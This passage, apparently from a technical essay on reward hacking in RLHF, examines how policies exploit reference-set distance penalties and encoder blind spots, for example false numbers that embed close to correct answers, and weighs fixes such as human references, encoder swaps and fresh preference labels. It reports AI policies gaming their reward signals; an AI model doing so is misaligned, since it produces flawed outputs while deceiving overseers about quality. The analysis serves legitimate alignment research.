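Refreshing the reference set with the policy's own recent responses could remove the penalty's protection entirely. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit the policy moves, and the penalty is its squared distance from the reference mean. The best move is then 0.5 units. If the developers recenter the reference set on the policy after each round, the policy moves 5 units in ten rounds but is never more than 0.5 units from its current reference mean.

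Wang and Huang distinguish gaming a fixed evaluation from degrading the evaluation itself, though they offer only conjectures about the second. If the reference set is built from the policy's outputs, the evaluation could degrade without deliberate manipulation, because common exploits would come to count as typical.

References written or approved by people avoid this drift. They could also make the penalty fairer to good responses that the original set didn't cover. But they can't help the penalty detect differences that the encoder barely represents. If the encoder gives an answer with a false number almost the same vector as the correct answer, the false answer will stay close to the reference set even after more correct answers are added.

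Changing the encoder could help, since a new encoder may detect differences that the old one missed. In tests by Song and colleagues, texts that fooled one model often failed to fool another. But the benefit may not last once the new encoder becomes part of the objective, as happened with the second detector layer in Borji's image experiment.

Developers who switch encoders should probably keep the old one in the penalty too. If they replace it, the policy may return to exploits that only the old encoder could detect. Keeping every encoder takes more compute and discourages more responses that are good but unusual. Developers could instead retrain the encoder on pairs of good responses and discovered exploits, then freeze it again. Judging by the retrained counseling reward model, this could correct the known failures but leave others for the policy to find.

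The remaining option is to collect new preference labels on the policy's own responses and retrain the reward model, which addresses the errors directly. Comparing the starting model's responses with those of a policy that has drifted can be especially informative. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among the starting model's responses, and training has shifted its average by 5. The average squared difference in that feature is 2 between two responses from the starting model, but 27 between one response from the starting model and one from the trained policy. The second comparison therefore tests the reward head's weight on that feature much more strongly.

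*Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on reward hacking by research agents that use search tools, summarizes earlier work as showing that repeated rounds of RLHF can reduce overoptimization, with diminishing returns. New labels are expensive, and people can label an exploit only after the policy starts producing it. They must also recognize the fault. This is easy when a story mentions galaxies for no reason, but an expert may need some time to spot a plausible false claim.
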